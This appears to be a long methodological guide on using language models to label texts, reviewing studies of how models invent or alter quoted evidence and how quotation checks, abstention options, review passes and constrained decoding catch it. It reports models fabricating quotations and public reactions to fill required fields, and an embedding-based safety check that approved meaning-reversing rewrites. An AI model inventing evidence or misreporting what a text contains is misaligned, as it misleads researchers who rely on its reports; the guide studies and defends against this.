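*Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) also reports that giving models the original human guidelines improved results for every dataset and model tested. Unlike Çelebi and Penczynski, it found that reasoning models did consistently better. The disagreement may be partly because the 2026 paper compared reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same family, whereas Çelebi and Penczynski switched reasoning on and off in the same models.

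Çelebi and Penczynski acknowledge that the conditions in the economics study were favourable. The players wrote about a game with fixed rules, and the codebooks had precise definitions. The researchers also scored only messages on which two human coders had agreed, which excluded many of the hardest cases. Forum posts about personal experiences are more varied, and people may disagree about them more often.

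### Why the results differ

The familiarity of the concept explains many of the differences. Definitions added little where models already had a workable idea of the label, as with promises, language inference and cooperation versus conflict. For toxicity, also a familiar concept, the correct definition raised accuracy by less than two points. Definitions helped most with technical scales and fine distinctions between political events.

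"Personal experience" is an everyday phrase, so it probably belongs with the familiar concepts. If so, a model may label obvious cases well without a definition but fail to follow a definition that departs from ordinary usage, such as one that excludes a typical "you" story about waiting for a bus. None of these experiments tested the "personal experience" label.

The larger models in the economics study made better use of long codebooks and were less sensitive to formatting, but larger models in the toxicity study were not consistently easier to correct. The effect of size is also hard to separate from that of age, because most of the evidence that models don't follow the definitions they are given comes from models released between 2023 and early 2025, and the political event study used only small ones.

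How a definition is changed matters at least as much. A researcher would not write a codebook that gives the name "aid" to a threat, and a model can fail that test while following sensible definitions well. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*. They collected competing definitions of six concepts, including protest, terrorism and hate speech, from published datasets and studies. Three recent models, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B, labelled the same texts under each definition. As a control, the researchers also reworded some definitions without changing their rules.

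Replacing a definition with a competing one changed 1.8 to 7.0 times as many labels as rewording it did. The difference appeared for every concept and every model, which is good evidence that recent models respond to the rules in a definition and not only to its wording. Even replacing the Crowd Counting Consortium's 2021 definition of protest with its own 2024 version lowered the share of texts that the models counted as protests by 1.7 to 8.5 percentage points.

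However, Mamaev and colleagues measured only whether labels changed, not whether the new labels were correct. In their largest result, Claude Sonnet 5 changed 61.0% of its labels between definitions of fake news, but the texts were single sentences that lacked information some of the definitions required, such as facts about the news outlet. For five of the six fake-news prompts, the model gave nearly every text the same label, so it hardly distinguished between them.

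Sometimes the problem is in the codebook. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a codebook for identifying credit claiming. After several rounds of training and revision, its original coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. The original team had presumably settled many difficult cases in discussion without writing all the answers down. A model has only the written codebook, so some of its apparent failures to follow a definition may be cases that the definition doesn't settle.

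### Labels and evidence

These studies all score labels, and none checks whether the evidence a model cites is in the text. Misjudging what a concept covers is a different error from inventing evidence for it, so the 34.8% rescue rate does not mean that a fuller prompt would remove about a third of invented quotations.

Mohammadi and colleagues came closest, because they also scored explanations. For three tasks, they used ROUGE, which measures how many words an explanation shares with a reference explanation. Adding definitions and examples raised GPT-4's ROUGE score on hate speech from 0.05 to 0.31, while its MCC for the labels fell from 0.33 to 0.30. But ROUGE can't reliably distinguish invented quotations from genuine ones, because either kind can share many or few words with the reference.

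In the fact-checking task, the models had to give the numbers of the sentences that supported a claim instead of quoting them. GPT-4's choices had an F1 score of 0.71 without definitions and 0.73 with the experts' definitions. The other three models' scores changed by no more than 0.01.

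## Why does a definition not stop invention, and what works better?

To label a post "contains personal experience", a model has to decide whether the post reports an event and whether that event meets the definition. A definition helps only with the second decision. In the bus-line example, the invented sentence "I waited forty minutes in the rain" meets the definition because it describes something happening to the author on a particular occasion. But the post doesn't contain that sentence, and a definition of experience, however detailed, can't help the model notice that.

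### Concept errors and evidence errors

A concept error is a wrong judgement about whether something in the text fits the label, such as counting a rider's quoted complaint as the author's experience. An evidence error is a mistake about what the text contains, such as the invented wait in the rain. Defining the label to exclude events that happened to other people could correct the concept error, but it would not stop the model from inventing the wait.

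A stricter definition could even make an invention more convincing. Suppose a researcher adds that the author must mention a particular day and place. A model that invents evidence could then write "Last Tuesday I waited forty minutes at the station", which fits the new definition better than a vaguer invention would. This prediction follows from how models generate text, but none of the studies covered here tested it.

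The counter-argument is that most wrong labels come from borderline texts, which clear exclusions can settle. Exclusions can fix those errors but may not stop a model from inventing experiences, so their benefit depends on how common each error is. Suppose that 100 posts report no first-hand experience, and that 20 of them are near-misses such as reported speech or advice. A model wrongly labels 10 of the near-misses as first-hand and invents an experience for 4 of the other 80 posts. A definition that settled every near-miss would cut the false-positive rate from 14% to 4%. If the model had instead misread 4 near-misses and invented experiences for 10 other posts, the same definition would only cut the rate to 10%.

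The best evidence on this mix favours the counter-argument. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (Dunivin, Noori and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o applied six labels to 3,149 emails in which members of the Apache Software Foundation, which supports open-source software, assessed new projects. One researcher then checked 60 positive answers for each label and found that about 100 of the 360 were wrong, with error rates from 8% to 53% depending on the label.

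The team sorted all these errors into two types, both of them concept errors. In a "misinterpretation", the model violated the label's definition, often by ignoring an explicit exclusion. In a "meta-discussion" error, the email's writer debated a criterion without applying it, for example by questioning whether a policy existed. The team needed no separate category for made-up evidence, although "misinterpretation" could include some of it because it covered any passage unrelated to the label.

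The same audit shows that writing an exclusion doesn't ensure that the model applies it. The definition of "mentor engagement" excluded emails that merely mentioned a mentor's perspective without judging the quality of the mentoring, but more than half of GPT-4o's positive answers for that label were still wrong. An earlier test on 120 emails had not revealed errors on this scale, with F1 scores between 0.74 and 1.00 across the six labels.

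Some exclusions do seem to work. *Prompts in the Wild* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to label 57,640 prompts that programmers had written into their software, and an expert checked the results for 100 of them. The model labelled the type of text that each prompt supplied as input and the type it requested as output. "Short text" was an option in both tasks, but only the input instructions included a warning not to choose it unless the text was clearly short. GPT-4.1 wrongly chose "short text" for 2 of 227 inputs (0.9%) and 17 of 111 outputs (15.3%). This difference is consistent with an effective exclusion, but inputs and outputs differ in other ways, so it isn't a controlled comparison.

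### When the prompt suggests the answer

A definition may also add errors, because naming a feature can suggest that it is there. Another of Basmov and colleagues' tasks gives an unusually clear test, because the feature is a word that either occurs in the text or doesn't. GPT-4.1 had to list every place where a programmer's prompt explicitly named a human language, as in "respond in French". The instructions already contained most of the usual safeguards:

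- a definition of an explicit mention;
- an exclusion for phrases such as "Turkish food";
- a demand for the exact words, which had to include the language's name;
- permission to return an empty list.

In 11 of the 143 items that the expert checked, the model reported an explicit mention of English when the programmer had written in English but had not named the language. In another item, the model invented a mention without even that basis. It also counted "Chinese medicine" as a mention of a language, despite the exclusion for "Turkish food". The 143 items include correctly identified mentions, so 11 in 143 (7.7%) is not a false-positive rate.

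The errors may have another cause besides suggestion. In an earlier field of the same answer, the model had to state which languages the programmer had used, so it had often written "English" shortly before listing the mentions. Basmov and colleagues describe the 11 errors as confusion between the two questions. Asking each question in a separate request might have prevented some of the errors, but the team did not test this.

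A question about a missing object can lead an image model to answer even after its output has expressed doubt. *PVFH-Bench* (2026) describes tests with such questions. In one, the picture shows a folded newspaper and the question is about a magazine. The model first described the object as "a newspaper or a large magazine", then treated it as the magazine and answered. In another, the model wrote that no license plate was visible, then considered nearby signs as substitutes and gave a position anyway. The question "Which sentence describes the author's experience?" has the same fault, because it assumes that such a sentence exists. The comparison is only an analogy, since text and images may differ in this respect.

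A related risk is leakage, in which wording from the prompt ends up in the answer. If a definition includes the example "I waited an hour at the clinic", a model might offer a version of that sentence as evidence from the bus-line post. Basmov and colleagues' results suggest that this is rare, at least for GPT-4.1. Their instructions for twelve prompting techniques, such as giving the model a role, included sample quotations to show what evidence looks like. The expert checked 1,200 answers and found three that reported a feature the text lacked. Basmov and colleagues attribute none of the errors they list to copied examples, though they didn't design the study to look for leakage.

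### An expert guidebook for detecting AI text

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) measured how false positives in AI-text detection change when the prompt describes the features to look for. They first asked five people who often write with AI models to judge 300 articles, half of them AI-generated. The majority verdict was wrong on only one article. The researchers then turned these experts' explanations into a guidebook of signs such as overused words ("vibrant", "crucial") and formulaic structure, and gave it to two models.

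| Model and prompt | AI articles detected | Human articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o with guidebook | 76.0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 42.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, with guidebook | 78.0% | 10.7% |
| o1 | 63.3% | 5.3% |
| o1 with guidebook | 46.7% | 0.0% |

The figures for o1 are averages of its results on the five sets of articles, because the overall detection rates printed in the paper (42.2% and 36.7%) don't match those results.

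In the first comparison, GPT-4o with the guidebook detected seven more of the 150 AI articles and wrongly flagged three more of the 150 human ones. Three extra false alarms could easily be chance. The increase in the false alarm rate from 2.0% to 10.7% when GPT-4o reasoned step by step is less likely to be chance. With the guidebook, however, o1 stopped flagging human articles altogether and missed many more AI ones.

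The same description therefore made one model more likely to say "AI" and the other less likely. A researcher who adds a definition should measure the false-positive rate before and after, because describing a feature can raise it. Russell and colleagues scored only the verdicts, so their results don't show whether the guidebook led either model to cite features that the articles lacked.

### Alternatives to a longer definition

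Researchers and programmers have tried several other changes, and the evidence for them varies widely.

| Change | What it might prevent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A "none" or "undecided" option | Invention to fill a required field | Controlled tests with mixed results |
| A field that sorts near-misses | Concept errors | One programmer's report |
| A demand for verbatim wording | Altered quotations | Researchers' experience, without error rates |
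| Evidence before the label | Evidence made up to match a label | Controlled tests of accuracy, but not of invention |
| Sentence numbers | Invented and altered quotations | Used in practice, but not compared with copied quotations |
| A second model pass | Both kinds of error | Before-and-after comparisons |

### Letting the model answer "none"

*PhantomFill* has the most direct test of an abstention option. Thirteen models received social media posts without the text of any reply. One post, for example, had 12,400 likes and 870 replies. The models had to describe the public reaction, so any specific answer was an invention. Only the answer format changed. The models answered in free text, in a form that allowed "insufficient evidence" or an empty value in every field, or in a form that required an answer in every field. The table shows how often six of the models invented a reaction.

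| Model | Free text | Form with a way out | Form with required answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

Opus and Haiku have low rates in the last column because they usually refused to fill in the form, which would break most software that expects a completed one. GPT-5.5 filled in the required form every time and never invented a reaction when the form let it decline to describe one. That option did little for weaker models, and all nine open models still invented a reaction in 60% to 100% of trials. Five of them were also run with software that restricted their output to valid entries, including "insufficient evidence". In about 200 trials, they never declined to answer in the three fields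 that described the reaction.

An instruction did not reliably replace the option. In an earlier version of the task, telling models not to infer the public mood cut inventions in free text from 39% to 4%. With the required form, the same instruction failed for four of the six models tested, though each model had only ten trials.

The results also depended on the subject. Sonnet invented a public reaction in 90% of trials with either form, but it never invented the feelings or words of a customer whose call nobody had transcribed. A researcher can't assume a model that abstains on one task will abstain on another.

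An "undecided" option has improved labels as well as explanations. When Ji and colleagues added this option to their AI-text detection test, the six models' scores rose by 5.6% on average. GPT-4o's F1 score on its own texts rose from 73.5% to 79.7%, while small models gained less. As with the explanations, part of the gain may come from the changed answer key.

The option can also make models less accurate. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three recent small models true-or-false logic questions that all had a definite answer. Adding "Unknown" as a third choice lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose it for 34.5% of the questions. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" had almost the same effect. One model's output described using "Cerulean" as a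 placeholder for uncertainty. On multiple-choice questions with four answers, the extra option made little difference.

Ling and colleagues conclude that the models abstained on questions they could answer. Without the option to abstain, the models got about 66% of those questions right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so an accuracy of 66% means *k* is about 32%. By this estimate, the models knew the answer to about a third of the questions they had declined, and abstaining on the rest was reasonable.

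A catch-all label can hide the feature a researcher is looking for. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026) tested models on Bengali social media posts and found that the models overused labels such as "No", "Neutral" and "Other". On average, they missed about 37 of the 46 posts that people had labelled hateful and 26 of the 35 labelled sarcastic.

Models can also choose the same kind of option too often or too rarely. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested small models that identify birds in photographs. Adding "None of the above" to a list that still contained the right answer lowered one model's accuracy from 61.4% to 55.7%. Another model chose "None of the above" 3.2% of the time when it was the only right answer.

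For "contains personal experience", a model can already answer no, so the label doesn't force it to invent anything. The evidence field is more likely to lead to invention, unless the prompt lets the model leave it empty. An "undecided" label is more useful for unclear posts, such as the one that advises riders to take an umbrella because "you wait forty minutes". A person could then read those posts. If the model also marks many clear cases "undecided", the option creates more work than it saves.

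### A field for near-misses

A programmer's informal account describes a different way to handle borderline cases. The programmer asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to find every file in a software project that defined an API, an interface that lets other programs request data. The model kept returning files that only tested or used an API, even when the prompt explicitly excluded them.

The programmer went back to a simple prompt and added one field where the model had to label each result as a definition, a test, a use, documentation or something else. The programmer then kept only the results labeled as definitions, which were exactly the right files. The account covers one project and gives no error counts, so it shows that the method can work but not how often.

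A likely reason for the improvement is that the model no longer had to choose between reporting a near-miss as a match and leaving it out. For "contains personal experience", the field could offer these choices:

- the author's own experience;
- someone else's experience;
- a hypothetical event;
- general advice;
- fiction;
- no experience.

A program would then count only the first choice as a yes. A separate choice would cover the rider who "waited forty minutes in the rain", so the model could report the wait without attributing it to the author. The last choice would cover the original bus-line post, which contains no near-miss. But a model that invents an experience for the author can just as easily pick the first choice, so the field mainly addresses concept errors.

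### Changing what counts as evidence

Asking for verbatim wording is the simplest change to the evidence field. *Attitudes and Willingness to Participate in Drug Clinical Trials* reports that doing so made quotations easier to verify, but gives no error rates. Two researchers still checked every quotation against the source and left out any they couldn't find.

Their final prompt asked for exactly two quotations per theme, which could lead the model to invent a second if the text contains only one. In the customer-service test in *PhantomFill*, GPT-5.5 invented complaints in 3 of 20 trials when the form required a minimum number of them. Asking for "up to two" quotations would allow the model to return only one.

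A prompt can also ask for the evidence before the label, although Elbakian and Carton found no gain in accuracy from this order. Basmov and colleagues used a stricter version for the twelve prompting techniques. GPT-4.1 wrote a short explanation, then listed exact quotations, and could answer yes only if it had found at least one.

The expert found 18 errors in 1,200 answers (1.5%), and in 14 of them the model had missed a feature. The model did much worse on explicit language mentions, for which it named the language before giving the words. But the tasks were different, and many of the 1,200 answers may have been easy, so the order can't explain the whole difference.

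To avoid copying, the researcher can number the sentences and have the model return a number, which a program uses to retrieve the original words. The model then can't alter the quotation, and a mistake such as returning "3" for the two-sentence bus-line post is obvious. The model can still choose the wrong sentence, and it needs a way to return no number so that it isn't forced to choose a sentence when none is relevant. Mohammadi and colleagues used sentence numbers in their fact-checking task but did not compare them with copied quotations, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

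### Having a model review the first answer

Dunivin and colleagues added a second pass to catch wrong labels. In a new request, they gave GPT-4o the email, the label's definition and the explanation from the first answer. They told it to check for the two known types of error and to reject the label only if no valid reason for it remained. The second pass covered only positive answers, about 15% of the total, for the four labels with the most errors.

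| Label | Positive answers that were wrong | F1 before review | F1 after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor engagement | 53% | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Technical and market | 47% | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Cultural alignment | 27% | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Policy compliance | 20% | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The review helped most where the first pass was least accurate, but it also removed some correct labels. In the sample of 60 positive answers for mentor engagement, the published rates imply that the review rejected 27 of the 32 wrong labels and 7 of the 28 correct ones. It covered only positive answers, so it could not recover labels the first pass had missed.

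The gains may be smaller on new texts, since the team used the same checked answers to identify the common errors and to evaluate the review. They also gave the reviewer extra warnings, such as to be suspicious when authors only say they are mentors, but did not test whether adding those warnings to the first prompt would have worked equally well.

This reviewer could still approve an invented experience. It was told to treat a label as correct unless the first answer had misapplied the definition or mistaken a debate about a criterion for a judgement. An invented sentence such as "I waited forty minutes in the rain" would pass both tests. The reviewer has the original text and might notice that the sentence is missing, but it isn't told to check. A review prompt for personal experiences should tell the reviewer to check first whether the event is in the post, and only then whether it fits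 the definition.

*Improving Quantized Model Performance in Qualitative Analysis with Multi-Pass Prompt Verification* (Adeseye, Isoaho and Adeseye, 2026) used a reviewer with instructions closer to this. Llama 3.1 8B extracted themes and quotations from 82 interviews about workplace privacy, and a second prompt told it to remove anything that the transcript did not support. The share of unsupported statements fell from 22% to 9% for participants with little knowledge of privacy, and from 2% to 1% for experts. The team changed the original prompt at the same time, so the review may not account for the whole drop.

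The numbers are also open to doubt. The team tested eleven versions of the model, ten of them compressed to run on cheaper hardware. In every version, the rate of unsupported statements was exactly 20 percentage points higher for non-experts than for experts before the change, and exactly 8 points higher afterwards. Separate measurements would rarely produce the same gaps in all eleven versions. Until another team repeats the test, the argument for checking presence separately depends more on logic than on these results.

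## How can an invented quotation be caught?

An invented quotation is not in the text that the model received, so a program can catch it with a search. Altered quotations are harder. A search that is too strict rejects harmless differences, and one that is too loose accepts changes of meaning. A common solution is to start with the strictest comparison and loosen it in steps:

1. Search the source for the quotation, character for character (an exact match).
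2. Remove differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation style from both texts and search again (a normalised match).
3. If the quotation contains an ellipsis, search for the pieces around it in their original order (an elided match).
4. Find the passage whose spelling is closest to the quotation and score the similarity (a fuzzy match if the score is above a threshold).
5. Send the rest to a person, with the closest passage alongside.

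Zhang and colleagues used the first three steps to calculate verbatim compliance rates. The program should record which step found each quotation, because a fuzzy match is much weaker evidence than an exact one. It should also search the same version of the text that went into the prompt. *Co-Creating Neurorehabilitation Technology Alongside Lived Experience Experts*, for example, removed identifying details from its transcripts before giving them to the model. A search of the original transcripts could wrongly reject any quotation that included a replaced name.

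### Exact, normalised and elided matches

Searching the source for a quotation's exact wording rejects many quotations that the model did not invent. Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, note that models tend to correct typos, capitals and even factual errors as they copy text. In one of their examples, Llama 3.3 70B returned "Saint-Gaudens" from a text that had spaces around the hyphen. A programmer who publishes as danielsgriffin wrote an early quotation checker and found that Claude had corrected a paper's misprint "fine-turning" to "fine-tuning". PDF files cause further mismatches, for example when a word is hyphenated at the end of a line.

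The same search accepts quotations that are too short to prove anything. "The council" would match thousands of complaints about buses. A one-word quotation can also match part of another word. For example, a search for "rain" finds a match inside "train" in the longer bus-line post, which doesn't contain the word "rain". A researcher can avoid these problems by matching whole words only and having a person check quotations of fewer than, say, four words.

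Normalising the text before comparing it lets many quotations pass that differ from the source only in formatting. Zhang and colleagues' program converted everything to lower case, made quotation marks and dashes uniform, reduced runs of spaces to one, and removed reference markers and bullets. Of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations, 23.9% passed only because of this step.

But any difference the program ignores could occasionally change the meaning. In lower case, "US riders" becomes "us riders". Without punctuation, "No, buses stop here" becomes "No buses stop here". Chen and Ou removed all spaces, which suits Chinese because it is written without spaces between words, but in English this would make "now here" match "nowhere".

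The elided step lets a model shorten a quotation openly. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the pieces must occur in the cited section in their original order. The program ignores pieces shorter than ten characters, and at least two longer ones must remain. Applied to the bus-line post, this rule would accept two bad quotations:

- "Riders have … said 'the timetable is impossible'" attributes the driver's remark to the riders, but both pieces are in the post and in the right order.
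- "Riders have … never … complained to the council" reverses the meaning, but the program ignores "never" because it has only five characters.

Limiting the distance between the quoted pieces would help with long documents but not with a two-sentence post. Showing the reviewer the omitted words would expose both errors.

The elided step doesn't work when a model leaves out words without marking the gap, as GPT-4o did with the practitioner's complaint about childcare in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* Those quotations go on to the fuzzy step.

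### Transcripts and translations

These searches check a quotation against a text, not against what the speaker said. If speech-to-text software turns "can't" into "can", a quotation copied exactly from the transcript will pass the exact search but still misquote the speaker. Only someone who listens to the recording can find that error.

An exact search can also reject genuine quotations when the quotation and the source come from different records of the same speech. *TimeStampEval* (2025) describes a system that takes quotations from the official record of the US Congress and looks for them in automatic transcripts of the audio. The official record is not word-for-word, the transcription software gets words wrong, and models change punctuation or expand contractions even when told to quote verbatim. An exact search would therefore miss many of the quotations, so the system needs fuzzy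 matching.

Translation makes quotations harder to check. The neurorehabilitation team transcribed and translated their workshop recordings automatically before a model extracted information from them. A quotation that matches such a translation shows that the model copied correctly, but the participant never spoke those words. If the model itself translates as it quotes, searching for the quotation in the original text will fail even when the translation is faithful. To avoid this, a researcher can ask for quotations in the language of the supplied text, check them against that text, and keep the original passage beside each translation so that someone who reads both languages can compare them.

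### Close in spelling, opposite in meaning

The fuzzy step usually relies on edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. Dividing by the length of the longer string gives a score between 0 and 1:

similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer string

The table applies this formula to three altered quotations from the bus-line post, ignoring capitals.

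| Words in the post | Altered quotation | Similarity | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| the timetable is impossible | the timetable is impossible to keep | 1 − 8/35 = 0.77 | Adds a mild detail |
| the timetable is impossible | the timetable is not impossible | 1 − 4/31 = 0.87 | Reverses the meaning |
| Riders have complained to the council | I have complained to the council | 1 − 5/37 = 0.86 | Adds a first-hand experience |

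A threshold of 0.80 would reject the mildest change and accept the two harmful ones. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because any value low enough to accept the mildest change also accepts the other two. The problem is worse for long quotations. Adding "not" to a 200-character sentence gives a similarity of 0.98, whereas GPT-4o's shortened quotation about childcare scores only about 0.64 against its full source passage.

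Counting words instead of characters gives the same order. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that checks whether the ideas in a research paper are new, gives each quotation a score of 2*M*/*T*, where *M* is the number of matching tokens and *T* is the number of tokens in the quotation and the source passage combined. If each word is a token, "to keep" scores 0.80 and "not" scores 0.89.

A search for short runs of words makes different mistakes. *'The Order in the Horse's Heart'* (2026), a study of biblical allusions in Cormac McCarthy's novels, verified quotations from the King James Bible by searching for four-word fragments. If one matching fragment were enough, this method would correctly reject "the timetable is not impossible" but wrongly accept "I have complained to the council", because the post contains "complained to the council".

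A fuzzy match is therefore better for finding a passage than for approving a quotation. LangExtract, an open-source program described in Google's *Introducing LangExtract*, links every item a model extracts to a position in the source, but a position doesn't prove the wording is the same. *Alignment and Spans*, from the documentation for a related program called lang-extract, says a "fuzzy" result means the source has roughly the same content in different words, and advises users to check the text again if the wording must be exact.

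Danielsgriffin's checker shows the closest passage with the differences in colour, so a person can spot an added "not" at once. A program could also flag any fuzzy match whose differences include a negation, a number or a pronoun, which would catch both harmful changes in the table.

Deciding what to do with the label when a quotation fails the check is a separate step. *OpenNovelty* automatically withdraws a finding that earlier work undermines a paper's novelty if none of the supporting quotations pass. The same rule would correct the model's wrong "yes" for the original bus-line post, but it would also overturn a correct "yes" for the longer post if the model had invented the evidence. Sending such cases to a person avoids correcting some labels while making others wrong.

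### Matching by meaning

Some researchers use embeddings to find quotations whose wording has changed too much for a search. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. The usual measure of how close two embeddings *a* and *b* are is the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

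Adeseye and colleagues (May 2026) checked quotations that Llama 3.1 8B had extracted from interviews about workplace privacy. They first searched the transcript for the exact words, then compared the embedding of each quotation with those of transcript segments, using a threshold of 0.80. People checked the inconclusive cases.

This is a reasonable way to look for related content, but it can't confirm that the wording is exact. A good paraphrase should score highly, and a quotation check needs to catch paraphrases in quotation marks.

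High similarity scores don't guarantee the same meaning either. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" have very similar embeddings. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) uses a sentence about funding that "may be available" for a grant programme. Changing the phrase to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98.

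*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) tested a safety check that used embeddings to decide whether a rewritten instruction kept its meaning. The check missed all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and had a similarity score of 0.9608. All 56 scored at least 0.832, so a threshold of 0.80 would have missed them too. Adeseye and colleagues may have used a different embedding model, so their threshold could give different results. But their rates of unsupported statements may leave out some quotations that reverse what a participant said.

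Frias's explanation also applies to edit distance. Reversing a sentence's meaning usually requires changing only a word or two, while rephrasing it faithfully replaces most of the words. In Frias's examples, a typical reversal shared about 72% of its distinct words with the original, compared with 6% for a full rewording. A score that mostly reflects shared words will therefore tend to rank reversals above faithful paraphrases.

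Better embedding models reduce the problem. When reversals shared as many words with the original as paraphrases did, the best two of nine set-ups ranked them correctly 79% to 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One attempted fix combined the embedding score with a measure of shared words. It scored 75% on one set of test texts but only 53%, close to guessing, on a separately written set. The test sets were small, so these figures are rough.

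### Letting software insert the words

If the model gives only sentence numbers, a program can copy the quoted words from the source, which prevents wrong wording. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, credits Matt Yeung with naming this approach "Deterministic Quoting".

Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a feature of its Claude models, describes a ready-made form of this method. Software splits a document into sentences, the model points to sentences in a standard format, and the software fills in the quoted text. In an earlier version of the documentation, Anthropic guaranteed that each pointer would lead to a real place in the supplied documents. The passage may still be irrelevant, and the model may give no pointer at all. Anthropic warns that a request for only machine-readable output may produce few or no citations, and advises developers to check that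 every field has at least one.

A pointer to a whole sentence can be too imprecise. The second sentence of the bus-line post contains both the riders' complaint and the driver's remark, so a pointer to it wouldn't show which one the model relied on. A researcher can divide a transcript into blocks in advance, for example one for each speaker's turn.

Asking for character positions would be more precise, but models count characters badly. When Semin and colleagues asked for start and end positions, the models often gave positions in the middle of a word or outside the text. Inserting a position number before each word raised scores for finding names by 24 to 52 percentage points, but the method still did worse than the alternatives.

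Developers who run a model themselves can instead restrict which tokens it can write. Semin and colleagues' LogitMatch makes the model start each quotation with a token from the source, then either continue with the source's next words or end the quotation. However, if the same words occur twice in an interview, the quotation alone doesn't show which occurrence the model was quoting, or whether the interviewer or the participant was speaking.

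Štulc and Drchal (2026), in *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling*, prevent invented quotations by having the model copy the whole text and mark the relevant passages as it goes. At each step, software allows only tokens that continue the source or form a valid marker. The method failed in 56 of 255,312 answers from six open models (0.022%), always because the model never finished its reasoning or its answer.

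Without the restriction, the same prompts produced a wrong copy of the text in 34.6% of answers. A simpler method asked the models to list passages with some copied context. The software could not find this context for 8.5% of the passages. For legal documents, the figure was 22.4%.

The guarantee requires the model to repeat the whole text and the developer to have access to the model's token scores, which a chat service that returns only text doesn't provide. Constrained tagging was also less accurate than the simpler method on four of the six datasets, because the models often marked the wrong passages or too much text.

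They also marked passages in texts where nothing should have been marked. Constrained tagging did worse than the unrestricted version only on a set of toxic comments, almost half of which contained no passage that most annotators had marked as toxic. Part of the reason may be that the researchers discarded miscopied answers from the unrestricted version, which does not lower its score when the right answer is to mark nothing.

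The same could happen with personal experience. A model restricted to the words of the original bus-line post can't write "I waited forty minutes in the rain", because the post never uses "I". If it has already answered yes, it may quote the driver's remark instead. The restriction would then make the error harder to catch, because searching the post exposes an invented quotation but not a genuine, irrelevant one.

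### What a genuine quotation leaves unchecked

A quotation can match the text word for word and still come from the wrong speaker. If the transcript labels each turn, a program can reject quotations from the interviewer. This check misses words quoted from someone else within a turn, as when a participant repeats what a neighbour said or the bus-line author quotes a driver.

A quotation can also leave out the words that determine its meaning. "Waited forty minutes in the rain" is an exact quotation from "I have never waited forty minutes in the rain". Danielsgriffin acknowledged that the checker was little help with incomplete or out-of-context quotations. Showing the text around each quotation makes these errors easier to see, but someone still has to read it.

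Finally, the quotation may be complete and correctly attributed but fail to support the label. "The new bus line is often late" is the author's own statement, but it doesn't report a journey. A person or another model has to judge whether the quotation's meaning supports the label.

### Judging whether a quotation supports a claim

Zhang and colleagues used a judge model to rate each claim as fully supported, partly supported, not supported or contradicted, and took the majority of three ratings. The model received the question, the claim and its quotations but not the rest of the guideline, so it could not use other passages to fill gaps in the quoted evidence.

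For the label "contains personal experience", a judge also needs the surrounding text, because a short quotation can leave out the "if" or "would" that makes an event hypothetical. Having the judge assess the quotation twice, once alone and once in context, helps distinguish a quotation that is too short from one that is misleading. Any further evidence the judge quotes also needs checking. When Zhang and colleagues had a model search for missing evidence, they applied the same verbatim check to the passages it returned.

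To validate a judge, researchers compare its verdicts with those of people who haven't seen them. Simple agreement can be misleading, because a judge that always answered "supported" would agree often if most quotations were good. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the clinical study, two researchers independently labelled 70 cases. The first agreed with the judge on 64 of them (91.4%). Given how often each used the three categories (with "contradicted" counted as "not supported"), chance alone would produce 39.6% agreement, so κ = (0.914 − 0.396) / (1 − 0.396) = 0.858. κ was 0.810 between the second researcher and the judge, and 0.853 between the two researchers. The judge therefore agreed with the researchers about as well as they agreed with each other.

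Whenever the annotators disagreed with the judge, the judge had been stricter. Both annotators confirmed all 30 claims that the judge had called fully supported, but they considered four or five of the 30 "partly supported" claims fully supported. The judge was probably somewhat too strict, but with only 30 cases, up to about 10% of its "fully supported" verdicts could still be wrong.

*Judge's Verdict* (2025) also argues for measuring agreement as well as correlation. A judge that rated every answer one point too low would correlate perfectly with people and never agree with them. The paper compares a judge's average kappa with people against a human baseline of 0.801. It also calculates how far the judge falls from the human average, in standard deviations:

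z = (judge's κ − average human κ) / standard deviation of human κ

In one of its illustrations, a judge with a kappa of 0.79 and a z of −0.8 counts as human-like.

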